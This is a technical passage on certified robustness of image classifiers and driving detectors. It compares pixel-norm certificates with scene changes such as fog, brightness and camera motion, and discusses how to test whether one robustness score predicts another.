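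The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and along any one direction this cloud is a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives the right class on 99% of the cloud. In the worst case for g, f is wrong everywhere beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the attacker moves the image, and right everywhere else. That boundary is 2.33σ from the image, because 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. If the attacker moves the image by 2.33σ, the cloud moves with it, half of the copies end up beyond the boundary, and the vote is tied.

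This is why a classifier can remain accurate under heavy noise and still have a small radius. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 norm of about 194, but hardly any of that noise points in the direction an attacker would choose.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the votes alone can't guarantee a larger radius. For any change longer than R, there is a classifier f with the same vote shares for which g changes its answer. Beyond the radius, g may still be right, but proving that requires information the votes don't contain.

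The certified ImageNet classifiers have fairly small radii. The best classifier at each radius was provably right on 49% of test images at 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which lowered clean accuracy from 67% at a radius of 0.5 to 44% at 3.0.

### How far a scene change moves the image

The table compares these radii with three mild changes to a 224 × 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1. In the first row, the whole image becomes brighter by 0.1. The other rows assume a light 100 × 100 pixel sign (value 0.9) on a dark background (value 0.2).

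| Change | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | Multiple of the radius 1.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image brighter by 0.1 | 25.5/255 | 38.8 | 33 |
| Sign moves sideways by one pixel | 178.5/255 | 17.1 | 15 |
| Sign turns by 1° about its centre | about 154/255 | 12.2 | 10 |

For the brightness change, the ℓ2 distance is 0.1 × √150,528, or about 38.8. Moving the sign by one pixel changes only the two columns of pixels at its left and right edges, 600 values in all, but each changes by 0.7. Turning the sign by 1° moves the ends of its edges by less than a pixel. All of these changes lie far outside the certified ball and the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, though none would trouble a human driver.

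Pixel guarantees cover some scene changes. An ℓ∞ guarantee at 8/255 covers a uniform change of up to 8 grey levels out of 255, such as a slight difference in exposure. The ℓ2 radius of 1.16 covers a uniform change of only three quarters of a grey level. In the earlier fog example, the dark car 25 m away would change by no more than 8 grey levels only if visibility were at least about 1.5 km, which few drivers would call fog. More distant parts of the same image would still change by more than 8.

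More noise can't close the gap. If f gave the same class to all 100,000 noisy copies, the guaranteed radius would be about 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence. Covering a brightness change with an ℓ2 distance of 38.8 would therefore require σ of about 10, which is ten times the range from black to white. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels carry overlapping information. But doubling an image's height and width also doubles the ℓ2 distance of a uniform brightness change, so the gap stays about the same.

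### Why a larger ball also covers the wrong images

Even if researchers could certify a much larger radius, the guarantee would cover images with a different correct answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example using an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball and a strawberry. One altered copy looks almost identical to the original, at an ℓ2 distance of 24.3. Another copy, with the tennis ball removed, is only 23.2 away. A classifier certified to answer "tennis ball" everywhere within 24.3 of the original would also give that answer for the copy without the ball. Jacobsen and colleagues use the term excessive invariance for this fault, in which the model's answer stays the same when the correct answer has changed.

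The same can happen on the road. Suppose a pedestrian fills a patch 40 pixels wide and 100 high in a 224 × 224 RGB image, and differs from the background by 0.3 in every color channel of every pixel. Erasing the pedestrian changes the image by an L2 distance of 0.3 × √12,000, or about 33, which is less than the 38.8 for a uniform brightness change of 0.1. If a model's answer is provably constant over a ball around the original image large enough to cover the brightness change, the model must give the same answer with and without the pedestrian.

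Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turn this into a general argument. They define ε* as the size of the smallest change to an image that alters its correct class. If some harmless change is larger than ε*, as in the tennis ball photograph, no budget works, because a budget below ε* leaves out the harmless change and a budget above it forces the model to ignore a change that matters. A better measure of distance would solve the problem only if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. They prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, since anyone who had it could classify every image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

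They tested the argument on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a model certified to be right on 87% of test images under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4. Within that limit, they altered digits so that people would read them differently, for instance by moving an image towards the most similar example of another digit. The model agreed with human readers on 60% of the images altered by an automated search and on 12% of those altered by hand, about the rate expected from guessing. The certificate was still valid because the model's answer had not changed, but that answer no longer matched the digit people saw.

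A budget of 0.4 is 102/255, nearly thirteen times the usual 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which models could withstand such large changes. Changes within 8/255 usually can't erase a pedestrian from a road scene, so excessive invariance is no reason to distrust a certificate at that budget. It does give us a reason not to expect better training to extend pixel certificates to cover dusk. Even so, Tramèr and colleagues found that MNIST models trained for ℓ∞ budgets below 0.1 were already more prone to excessive invariance than undefended models.

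### Certified classifiers in synthetic fog and snow

A certificate that doesn't cover the change from clear to foggy could still be useful in bad weather, because smoothing adds noise to whatever image the camera delivers, including a foggy one, and computes a radius around that image. Its usefulness then depends on whether g gives the right answer for the foggy image and whether the radius is still large.

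In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10 with 15 common corruptions at five severities. They compared three ways of training the base classifier for smoothing: adding noise to the training images, combining noise with adversarial training, and training directly for a larger radius. Their score is the average certified radius, which counts as zero for every image that g misclassifies, so the score can fall because of wrong answers, smaller radii or both.

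The average radius fell by up to 54% under synthetic fog, frost and snow and changes of brightness and contrast. It fell less under noise, pixelation and JPEG compression. Other classifiers, trained for accuracy under corruptions, kept high accuracy on these images, so the images were still recognisable. In a second test, Sun and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to the images, from broad light and dark bands to fine stripes, each with an ℓ2 norm of 4. All three methods had average radii below 0.3 for the broad and medium patterns and did well on the fine ones.

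Certified radii may shrink in fog and at dusk because smoothing noise changes each pixel independently, producing fine grain, whereas fog and dusk change large areas together. Different training can partly fix this. When Sun and colleagues trained on images altered with patterns of every size, the average certified radius on their CIFAR-10 corruption tests was, on average, 18.3% larger than with other training methods. Their results concern filters on small images, so they are weak evidence about real fog. But they show that a good certificate on clean images can shrink a lot under the conditions in which a driver would most want it.

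### Smoothing over the scene parameter

If pixel noise gives too little information about a change of brightness, the tester can vary the brightness instead. The steps are the same as before, except that each copy gets a single random brightness change rather than separate noise on every pixel, and the radius is in units of brightness. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and the same votes as before (0.99 and 0.01), R is 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23, which is more than twice the brightness change of 0.1. A brightness change of 0.23 has an ℓ2 distance of about 90 in pixel terms, and no pixel certificate comes close to that. The brightness certificate covers only the images along a single line, rather than a ball, so it excludes those in which the pedestrian has vanished.

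The calculation works because brightness changes add up, so brightening by 0.05 and then by 0.10 is the same as brightening by 0.15. *TSS* (2020) calls a transformation *resolvable* if applying it twice is always the same as applying it once with some combined parameter. *General Lipschitz* (2023) extends the method to combinations of resolvable transformations. Brightness changes are no longer resolvable if the software clips bright pixels at white, as cameras do, because a second change can't restore the lost detail.

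The simple fog formula also has this property, because adding fog of density β₁ and then fog of density β₂ gives exactly the image for density β₁ + β₂, as long as the fog's brightness stays the same. A certificate over fog density is therefore possible in principle. It would need the distance to every pixel, a single fog brightness for the whole scene, and noise that never makes the density negative. This last requirement rules out Gaussian noise and changes the radius formula.

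Rotation is harder to certify because most new pixels fall between old ones, so the software blends neighbouring values, and rotating twice by 5° blurs the image more than rotating once by 10°. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) bounds the blending error. Depending on how the bound is obtained, the guarantee is heuristic, holds for a distribution of images, or holds for the individual image. *GSmooth* (2022) reports the first non-zero certified accuracy for several transformations that are not resolvable, including rotational, defocus and zoom blur, although the accuracy is lower than for simple transformations.

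Another approach, Semantify-NN by Mohapatra and colleagues, adds layers in front of the network to compute the altered image from a parameter, such as a rotation angle. The angle becomes an input with a bounded range, so existing verification tools for norm-bounded inputs can check the extended network.

A change of viewpoint is also hard to cover, because one photograph doesn't show the far side of a car. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) proposes ViewRS, which smooths over viewpoint parameters, and points out that no explicit formula turns a single image into the view from another angle. The tester has to supply the other views from a 3D model or a reconstruction.

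### Certified camera movements

In *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) obtained certificates in metres and degrees by using a detailed 3D point cloud, a set of coloured points that fills in every surface. They simulated 20 household objects, one at a time, on a small table in a 3 m × 3 m room. For each test image, they moved the virtual camera at random 1,000 times, took a classifier's most common prediction across the resulting views, and computed the radius from the same formula at 99% confidence. The smoothed classifier was right on 84.2% of unaltered images, and on 81.7% it was provably right for every camera movement of up to 0.1 m towards or away from the object.

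They also certified ranges of ±0.05 m sideways and vertically, ±7° of roll, and ±2.5° of pitch and yaw. Their theorem covers some combined movements if the combination fits within a single budget, but the experiments varied one axis at a time.

A car at 30 miles per hour travels 0.1 m in less than a hundredth of a second, so these certified ranges are more relevant to a badly mounted camera than to driving. They are narrow even for a badly mounted camera. *NCGR* (2026), a method for correcting errors in a detector's assumed camera positions, was tested with errors of 3° to 15° about each axis and up to 0.1 m in position. The certified pitch and yaw ranges stay below 3°. A certificate for driving would also need a point cloud of the whole street, including moving traffic and surfaces hidden from the camera.

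*Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds a scene certificate from ordinary pixel certificates. It divides the range of camera movement into small steps, renders an image at each step, and computes an ℓ2 radius around each image. If the steps are fine enough, each pixel in an intermediate view has the value it had in one of the two neighbouring images, so the view is at most d/√2 from the nearer one, where d is the ℓ2 distance between the two images. If d/√2 is smaller than the smallest radius for every neighbouring pair, and g gives the same answer at every step, the ℓ2 balls around the images together cover the whole range of movement.

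So a guarantee against small pixel changes can imply a guarantee against a scene change if there are renderings that link one ball to the next. The original certificate around one photograph doesn't provide those renderings. On the simulated objects, this method reached about 80% certified accuracy with 30% of the projected images needed for smoothing over camera positions. One version works from a point cloud captured in a single frame, which is easier to obtain than a model of the whole room.

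### A certificate for detecting the car ahead

Huang, Chu and colleagues, in *COMMIT*, apply the same idea of linked pixel certificates to detectors that locate cars in three dimensions. A detector outputs numbers rather than a vote, so they take the median of its outputs over noisy copies of the camera image and the lidar data, and prove how far that median can move. They put one car in front of the test vehicle in CARLA and certified two kinds of change, turning the car by up to 30° either way and placing it anywhere from 10 to 15 m ahead. They tested each kind in 62 scenarios, which varied the car's colour and whether there were buildings and pedestrians. For the rotations, they computed 1,000 noisy outputs at each of 600 steps of 0.1°, for an overall confidence of 95%.

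Detection and localisation were certified separately. A scenario counts as a certified detection if the confidence never falls below 0.8, and as a certified box if the three-dimensional IoU never falls below 0.5. Each cell below gives the percentage of scenarios with a certified detection, then the percentage with a certified box.

| Detector | Sensors | Car turned up to ±10° | Car turned up to ±30° | Car 10–15 m ahead |
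|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8 / 0 | 75.8 / 0 | 27.4 / 0 |
| SECOND | lidar | 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CLOCs | both | 88.7 / 100 | 50.0 / 53.2 | 61.3 / 48.4 |
| FocalsConv | both | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| MVX-Net | both | 100 / 0 | 99.7 / 0 | 85.5 / 0 |

All five detectors scored 100% on both measures without any transformation. *COMMIT*'s summary cites certified detection in all scenarios and certified boxes in 53% for turns of up to 30°, but these figures come from different detectors. FocalsConv was certified to detect the car in every scenario but had no guarantee about its location, while CLOCs had the certified boxes but certified detection in only half of the scenarios. The 99.7% certified share for MVX-Net can't be right, because a certified share is a lower bound and the same smoothed detector kept its confidence in only 93.5% of scenarios when the team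 searched for bad angles.

Turning the car ahead by 30° changes the image far more than 8/255, so these guarantees cover a scene change that matters in traffic. However, the camera images measured only 64 × 87 pixels. The distance range ends at 15 m, where all the detectors became much worse, while the stopping distance in the stop-sign test was about 25 m. The proof also assumes that the image never differs more between neighbouring steps than it does at the ends, which Huang and colleagues checked by experiment. Each certificate covers one simulated scenario with fixed light, weather and surroundings, so the percentages describe only those 62 scenarios, not the cars a vehicle will meet.

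### Flat signs and exact proofs

Certificates based on random sampling hold only with a stated confidence. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* argues that this isn't enough for safety-critical uses, because some certificates will be false. At 99% confidence per image, up to about ten in a thousand certificates could be false.

In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) avoid sampling for flat objects such as traffic signs and road markings. When a camera moves, the image of a flat surface changes by a homography, a formula that maps every point in the old view to a point in the new one, so no point cloud is needed. The researchers write each pixel's value as a function of the camera's movement and put straight-line bounds above and below that function. A verifier then checks whether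 any image within the bounds would change the network's answer.

They applied this to 100 images from each of three data sets, allowing the camera to turn by up to 5° or move by up to 1 m along one axis at a time. They certified none of the cases for networks that recognise German traffic signs, but the verifier ran out of time on 178 of them, so not every case is a proven failure. These networks were also known to be fragile under ordinary pixel attacks, so the result is weak evidence about how much pixel robustness would have helped.

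The networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs are more informative because their developers had hardened some of them with PGD. Durand and colleagues certified 61% of the digits and 69% of the photographs against roll, but only 5% and 10% against pitch, and 25% and 7% against yaw. The networks did worse on pitch and yaw than on norm-bounded pixel changes. Roll only rotates the picture, a change that training often includes, whereas pitch and yaw distort its perspective. Larger movements also lowered the certified share, which for digits fell from 76% for yaw of up to 1° to 25% at 5° and zero at 10°.

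They also tested a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They certified 16% of its test images for camera movements of up to 10 cm and 1% for rotations of up to 1°. Its developers had not trained it for robustness of any kind, so the results show how little can be guaranteed about an ordinary network when the camera moves, but not how much robust training would help.

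## What it means for one robustness score to predict another

Pixel certificates cover almost none of the scene changes that matter on the road, but a pixel score could still predict how well a detector works in fog or at dusk. A low resting pulse predicts a good marathon time because both reflect fitness. Similarly, some property of a detector, perhaps a reliance on the outlines of objects rather than on fine grain, could help it against both small perturbations and scene changes. The pixel score would then be an easy way to detect that property.

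"Predict" can mean two things here. The *association* claim is that existing detectors with higher pixel-norm robustness also do better under scene changes. The *intervention* claim is that making a detector more robust to pixel perturbations, usually by adversarial training, also improves it under scene changes. The association can hold without the intervention working, for example if a third factor improves both kinds of robustness.

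Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. An earlier study had found a correlation near 0.95 between classifiers' accuracy on images with altered colours and their accuracy on neighbouring video frames. (The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they show no linear trend.) Taori and colleagues tested a classifier trained on images with altered saturation. Its accuracy dropped by only 1% under such changes, against 12% for an ordinary classifier, but on video it dropped by 18%, against 19% for the ordinary one. The training made the classifier more robust to saturation changes but barely helped on video.

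An intervention can also improve robustness to scene changes when the two robustness scores show no association. If every ordinary detector scores zero under attack, pixel scores can't be used to predict which one does better in fog, but adversarial training might still help in fog, or it might do harm. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) cites earlier work in which adversarial training lowered robustness to changes in the data, and identifies conditions under which adversarial perturbations raise it.

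### What a buyer, a developer and a regulator need

If pixel and scene robustness scores are associated among detectors like those on offer, the detector with the higher pixel score will probably do better in fog. A carmaker buying a finished detector doesn't need to know why the scores are associated.

A developer deciding whether to use adversarial training needs the intervention claim, that the training itself makes a detector more robust to scene changes. In Zhang and Wang's experiments, adversarial training lowered a detector's clean mAP by at least 20 points. A correlation between robustness scores across other people's detectors is no evidence that the training would improve the developer's detector in fog.

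If a regulator makes a minimum pixel score a condition of approval, developers will train to reach it, and an association between pixel and scene robustness found among detectors built before the rule may not hold for those built to satisfy it. The regulator needs the association to hold after the rule takes effect. To limit failures on the road, the regulator also needs to know what failure rate a given pixel score implies.

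### Clean accuracy as a common cause

The simplest reason two robustness scores might rise together is that both depend on the model's accuracy on ordinary images, called clean accuracy. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because the permitted perturbations include leaving the image unchanged. Accuracy after a scene change usually tracks clean accuracy too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) rescaled both accuracies for many models and fitted straight lines to them. For 790 classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs, tested under a synthetic fog filter, the line accounted for 99% of the variation. For 39 models that estimate the pose of rendered objects, tested under new lighting and textures, it accounted for 97.5%.

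They offer a simple mathematical model of why this happens. Treat each image as a point, each of two classes as a round cloud of points, and the classifier as a flat boundary between the clouds. A change of conditions moves the clouds closer together by a factor α, widens them by a factor γ, and shifts them in a random direction. An image has so many dimensions that a random shift runs almost parallel to the boundary and changes few answers. What remains is

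Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ is the same conversion into standard deviations as in the certified radius. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, the values in their simulation, clean accuracies of 80%, 90% and 98% become 72%, 82% and 92%. Every classifier loses accuracy, but their order stays the same.

The argument fails if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction of the shift, because they can point it straight at a decision boundary. Searching for the most damaging sun angle and fog density is one way to choose the direction like this. Worst-case semantic robustness may therefore not follow the line even where the semantic failure rate does.

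Some ordinary shifts also break the pattern. Miller and colleagues tested models that detect tumours in tissue slides. Models with 95% accuracy on slides like those in their training data scored between about 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% on slides from a new hospital. Testing is needed to show whether fog on a motorway behaves like the CIFAR-10 filter or like the new hospital.

Clean accuracy can also hide a link between the two scores, because hardening a model against pixel perturbations usually lowers its clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares hardened classifiers with undefended ones and reports a substantial loss even when both have the same architecture. A hardened model may therefore do badly in fog because it is less accurate in general, even if the hardening itself helps.

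### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues separate robustness from general quality with two definitions. Let acc₁(f) be the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test set and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted one. They first estimate a baseline β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with clean accuracy x. To do so, they take models with no robustness training and no extra training data, convert each accuracy x to ln(x/(1 − x)), and fit a straight line. The conversion stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so that going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, counts for far more than going from 50% to 51%. *Effective robustness* is what a model achieves beyond the baseline:

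ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

In their example, one model falls from 0.80 to 0.75 and the other from 0.90 to 0.76. To show the calculation, the last two columns below add an invented baseline, ln(β/(1 − β)) = 0.9 · ln(x/(1 − x)) − 0.5.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop | Expected shifted accuracy | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.68 | +0.07 |
| b | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.81 | −0.05 |

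Taori and colleagues would call model a the more robust of the two, which is the right reading for a researcher asking what makes models robust. But a driver in the shifted conditions would be very slightly better off with model b.

*Relative robustness* covers the driver's interest. If a developer applies some robustness training to model f and gets f′, then

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

A developer might start from an ordinary model that falls from 0.90 to 0.81 and use adversarial training to turn it into model a. Effective robustness rises from about 0 to +0.07, but τ is −0.06, so the trained model makes more mistakes in the shifted conditions than the original. Taori and colleagues say both numbers should be positive, but most of their adversarially trained classifiers did not achieve this on video frames.

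Effective robustness has also reached detectors. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*, collected 6,782 images of COCO's object categories in bad weather or as paintings, cartoons, sketches, tattoos and handmade objects. They fitted the baseline to 11 older detectors and got a slope of 0.45, so that

ρ = mAP on COCO-O − 0.45 × mAP on COCO

| Detector | mAP on COCO | mAP on COCO-O | ρ | mAP on weather images |
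|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 backbone | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.4 | 25.1 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 18.5 | −1.5 | 30.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, PVTv2-B2 backbone | 45.6 | 24.9 | +4.3 | 37.8 |

Deformable DETR beats the ResNet-50 detector on every score except ρ, because it gains less on the shifted images than expected from its gain on clean ones. The two strongest detectors differ by about 1 point on COCO and by 7.6 points on the weather images. For driving, the weather score is more relevant than an average that gives tattoos and sketches equal weight.

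### Removing clean accuracy from a correlation

A partial correlation gives the association between two scores after removing what a third one accounts for. Call the pixel score P, the semantic score S and clean accuracy C. Fit one straight line that predicts P from C and another that predicts S from C, then correlate what is left over. The result is

r(P,S given C) = [ r(P,S) − r(P,C) · r(S,C) ] / √[ (1 − r(P,C)²) · (1 − r(S,C)²) ]

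Clean accuracy can fully account for a sizable correlation between pixel and semantic scores. Suppose the two correlate at 0.6, while clean accuracy correlates at 0.8 with the pixel score and 0.75 with the semantic score. The numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, so among detectors with equal clean accuracy, a higher pixel score doesn't go with a higher semantic score. A buyer who already has the clean scores can't predict the semantic scores any better by adding the pixel scores. A buyer who has neither is better off asking for the clean scores, which are easier to obtain and correlate better with the semantic scores.

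Hardened models can produce the opposite case, in which the raw correlation hides a strong link. If the pixel score correlates with clean accuracy at −0.6, the semantic score still correlates with it at 0.75, and the two robustness scores correlate with each other at −0.1, their partial correlation controlling for clean accuracy is 0.66.

The partial correlation removes only the scores' linear dependence on clean accuracy. A large backbone or a very large pretraining set could still raise both scores, so even a high partial correlation doesn't establish the intervention claim.

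### When an attack leaves nothing to compare

A correlation between two robustness scores is informative only if the models differ enough on both. If ten detectors score between 0.0 and 0.3 mAP under attack and between 15 and 40 in fog, r depends on differences of a few tenths of a point under attack, which another random start of the attack could reverse. This is called a floor effect. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* describes ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 as too strong for analysing correlations because they reduce almost all segmenters to very low scores. A near-zero correlation from such data is not evidence that pixel and semantic robustness are unrelated.

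Testers can spread the scores out by using a smaller ε, such as the 0.5/255 and 2/255 that Taori and colleagues used. Cutting the number of attack rounds also spreads them out, but it favors models that only take more rounds to attack, as Mask2Former did. Testers can also record the ε at which each detector's mAP falls to half its clean value, which gives fragile detectors distinct scores too.

### Which models go into the pool

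The answer also depends on which models the researcher compares. In this invented example, fog scores rise with pixel scores inside each group.

| Group | mAP under attack | mAP in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary detectors | 1, 2, 3 | 30, 34, 38 |
| Three hardened detectors | 20, 22, 24 | 20, 24, 28 |

The correlation is exactly 1 within each group and −0.76 across all six detectors. A buyer should pick the highest pixel score when choosing among hardened detectors, but not when choosing among all six.

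The correlation between two robustness scores can depend on which models are compared. Taori and colleagues compared classifiers' robustness to common corruptions with their effective robustness on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. The correlation was 0.35 across all the models they compared and 0.76 within one category of specially trained models. Miller and colleagues studied models that identify animals in wildlife photographs, and plotted accuracy at new camera locations against accuracy at familiar ones. Models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those that weren't. A single correlation for "vision models" therefore means little unless it comes from models similar to the ones someone has to decide about.

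### How many models a correlation needs

Even a well-chosen pool is a sample. The usual 95% interval for a correlation comes from Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ · ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n models

For r = 0.3, z is 0.31. With 12 models, the standard error is 0.33, and converting the interval back to correlations gives a range from about −0.33 to 0.75, so the data could reflect a moderate negative link or a strong positive one. With 61 models, the number of detectors in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, the range is 0.05 to 0.51. For an observed correlation of 0.3, the interval excludes zero only with at least 44 models.

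The formula assumes independent models, but detectors that share a backbone or a training set tend to fail together, so sixty detectors built on five backbones may provide little more information than five detectors. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 classifiers but sorted them into ten groups and resampled whole groups to compute intervals.

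Testing on too few scenes causes a different error. If a detector fails in 5% of 200 test scenes, its true failure rate is known only to within about 3 percentage points either way. If the detectors' true rates differ by only 1 or 2 points, most of the measured spread between them is noise, which pulls the correlation towards zero.

### Ranking detectors and forecasting failures

A pixel score might rank detectors correctly by their robustness to scene changes without predicting their failure rates. Suppose three detectors score 30, 20 and 10 mAP under attack. They might miss 1%, 2% and 3% of stopped cars in fog, or 10%, 20% and 30%. The ranking is correct in both cases, which is enough for a buyer who must pick one of the three. But a regulator who allows at most 2% can't tell from the ranking which detectors meet the limit.

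Testing a forecast, unlike measuring a correlation, means fitting a formula on some models, using it to predict the failure rate of others, and reporting the average error in percentage points. Wei and colleagues did this for accuracy on photographs of images shown on a screen or printed on paper. They predicted it from clean accuracy and results on synthetic corruptions such as noise and blur, each time fitting the formula without any models from the group being predicted. Adding the synthetic results to clean accuracy cut the average error by 2.2 points for screens and 3.6 points for prints. With a fuller set of synthetic measures, the predictions were still off by about 3 points, under mild conditions. An error of 3 points hardly matters when comparing models 20 points apart, but it is too large for checking whether a model stays under a 2% failure limit. Fitting the formula also required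 other models' results on real photographs, so synthetic scores alone would not have produced a forecast.

### A study that could settle the question for one driving function

A decisive study could start with a function that must detect a stopped vehicle in the car's own lane on a motorway, by day or at dusk, on dry or wet roads, with visibility of at least 100 m. These conditions are the function's *operational design domain*.

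1. Set the pass mark. A detector passes a scene if it finds the vehicle before the stopping distance for that speed and road surface, and doesn't lose it again.
2. Draw 3,000 scenes at random from a distribution based on weather and traffic records, and run every detector on the same scenes. This number fixes a 2% failure rate to within half a point.
3. Assemble about 60 finished detectors from as many families as possible, for the association claim.
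4. Take ten base detectors from different families and retrain each of them four times, for equally long: normally, with adversarial training at 2/255 and at 8/255, and on scenes with varied fog and light. These runs test the intervention claim, and the normal retraining is the control.
5. Measure clean mAP, mAP under strong attacks on both detection losses at several values of ε, the semantic failure rate, and the worst case that a search finds within the operational design domain.
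6. Fix the analysis before seeing any results.

Testing every detector on the same scenes makes comparisons more precise. If one detector fails in 60 scenes and another in 40, and both fail in 30 of the same scenes, the 0.67-point difference in their failure rates has a standard error of 0.21 points, compared with 0.33 if each detector had been tested on separate scenes. The retraining comparisons are also more precise because each base detector serves as its own control. If the benefit of adversarial training varies between base detectors with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, ten base detectors are enough to estimate the average benefit to within about 0.4 points.

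Rendered scenes need a check against real ones, but nobody can stage 3,000 scenes on a test track. Wei and colleagues offer a way to choose which ones to stage. They ranked images by the average probability a classifier assigned to the right answer under synthetic corruptions. The riskiest 20% contained 67% of the failures on mild screen photographs and 45% on mild prints, compared with 58% and 36% when they ranked by the classifier's confidence on the clean image. A track team could pick scenes this way to find failures, but it would also need a random sample to estimate the failure rate, because scenes picked for their risk overstate it.

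The buyer would then look at the correlation between pixel score and failure rate among the detector families on offer, controlling for clean mAP, with an interval computed by resampling whole families. The developer would compare the hardened detectors' failure rates with those of detectors retrained normally and detectors trained on fog and varied light, the obvious alternative, since pixel hardening has to beat both. For the regulator, the study team would fit a model on the ordinary detectors that predicts failure rate from pixel score and clean mAP, then apply it to the hardened ones. If the hardened detectors fail more often than predicted, a regulator who requires a minimum pixel score would approve detectors that miss more stopped cars than expected.

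## Evidence from image classifiers

Most experiments that compare pixel robustness with robustness to other changes use image classifiers, because researchers have published hundreds of them, both ordinary and hardened against pixel attacks, for the standard data sets ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Neither is a driving data set, and a classifier only has to name what a picture shows, not locate it. But there are enough classifiers to test both the association claim and the intervention claim. Hardened classifiers usually do better than ordinary ones under noise and blur. Under fog, low contrast, new viewpoints and new backgrounds, they mostly do no better and often do worse.

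### 204 classifiers on unaltered photographs

Taori and colleagues ran one of the largest comparisons, testing 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The classifiers included 78 ordinary models, 86 with some kind of robustness training and 30 trained on far more images than the standard set. The conditions included synthetic changes, such as 38 corruption filters and PGD attacks limited to small perturbations, and natural shifts, which used unaltered photographs.

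The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, a new test set that researchers collected by repeating the original procedure, and ObjectNet, photographs people took of objects in their own homes with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Two more test sets consisted of single video frames. On all four, the accuracy of ordinary classifiers closely followed their clean accuracy. The fitted line accounted for nearly all the variation on ImageNetV2, 95% each on ObjectNet and one video set, and 83% on the other video set.

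For the classifiers with special training or extra data, Taori and colleagues then correlated robustness to synthetic changes with effective robustness on the photographs, which is accuracy beyond what the line predicts.

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruption filters | Correlation with robustness to pixel attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
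| Video frames, ImageNet-Vid | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Video frames, YouTube | 0.52 | 0.36 |

If the 116 classifiers with special training or extra data were independent, the 95% interval around their correlation of −0.05 would run from −0.23 to 0.13. That interval rules out a strong link in this pool, but the true one is wider because many of the classifiers share an architecture. Many also had no adversarial training, so their scores under attack may fall in a narrow range, which would weaken the correlation.

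ObjectNet comes closest to the changes of pose and surroundings that a vehicle meets. Classifiers that withstood pixel attacks better did slightly worse on it than their clean accuracy predicted. On video frames the correlation with pixel robustness was positive, but at 0.36 it accounts for only 13% of the variation, and robustness to corruption filters predicted the results better.

An average over many filters can hide a good predictor, so Taori and colleagues also checked each synthetic test separately. None predicted all the natural shifts. Accuracy under brightness changes and Gaussian blur tracked the results on new photographs better than most, but training classifiers on brightness changes or blur did not substantially improve their effective robustness on those photographs. A carmaker could use such a filter to compare finished models, but would gain little by training on it.

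Training on extra data was the only method that improved robustness to several natural shifts, and it didn't do so reliably. The best classifier trained this way cut the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another, trained on 300 million images, did slightly worse than expected from its clean accuracy.

### Neighbouring video frames

Hardening classifiers against pixel perturbations helped most clearly in a test of consistency across video frames. The test takes a labelled frame and up to ten frames on either side that look much the same to a person. A classifier passes only if it labels all of them correctly. Neighbouring frames differ by small changes across the image, so this is the natural shift most like a pixel attack.

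Adversarially trained classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on the other. But among ResNet-50 models, which can be compared directly, the adversarially trained versions scored on average 8.5 points lower than the ordinary version on the first set and 0.7 points lower on the second. Their accuracy fell less between the labelled frame and the worst frame, but it was already lower on the labelled frame.

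The ordinary ResNet-50 still scored higher on the video test, which already penalises flicker because it scores the worst frame. Steady detection does have some value in a vehicle, and detectors that found the sign and then lost it failed the stop-sign test.

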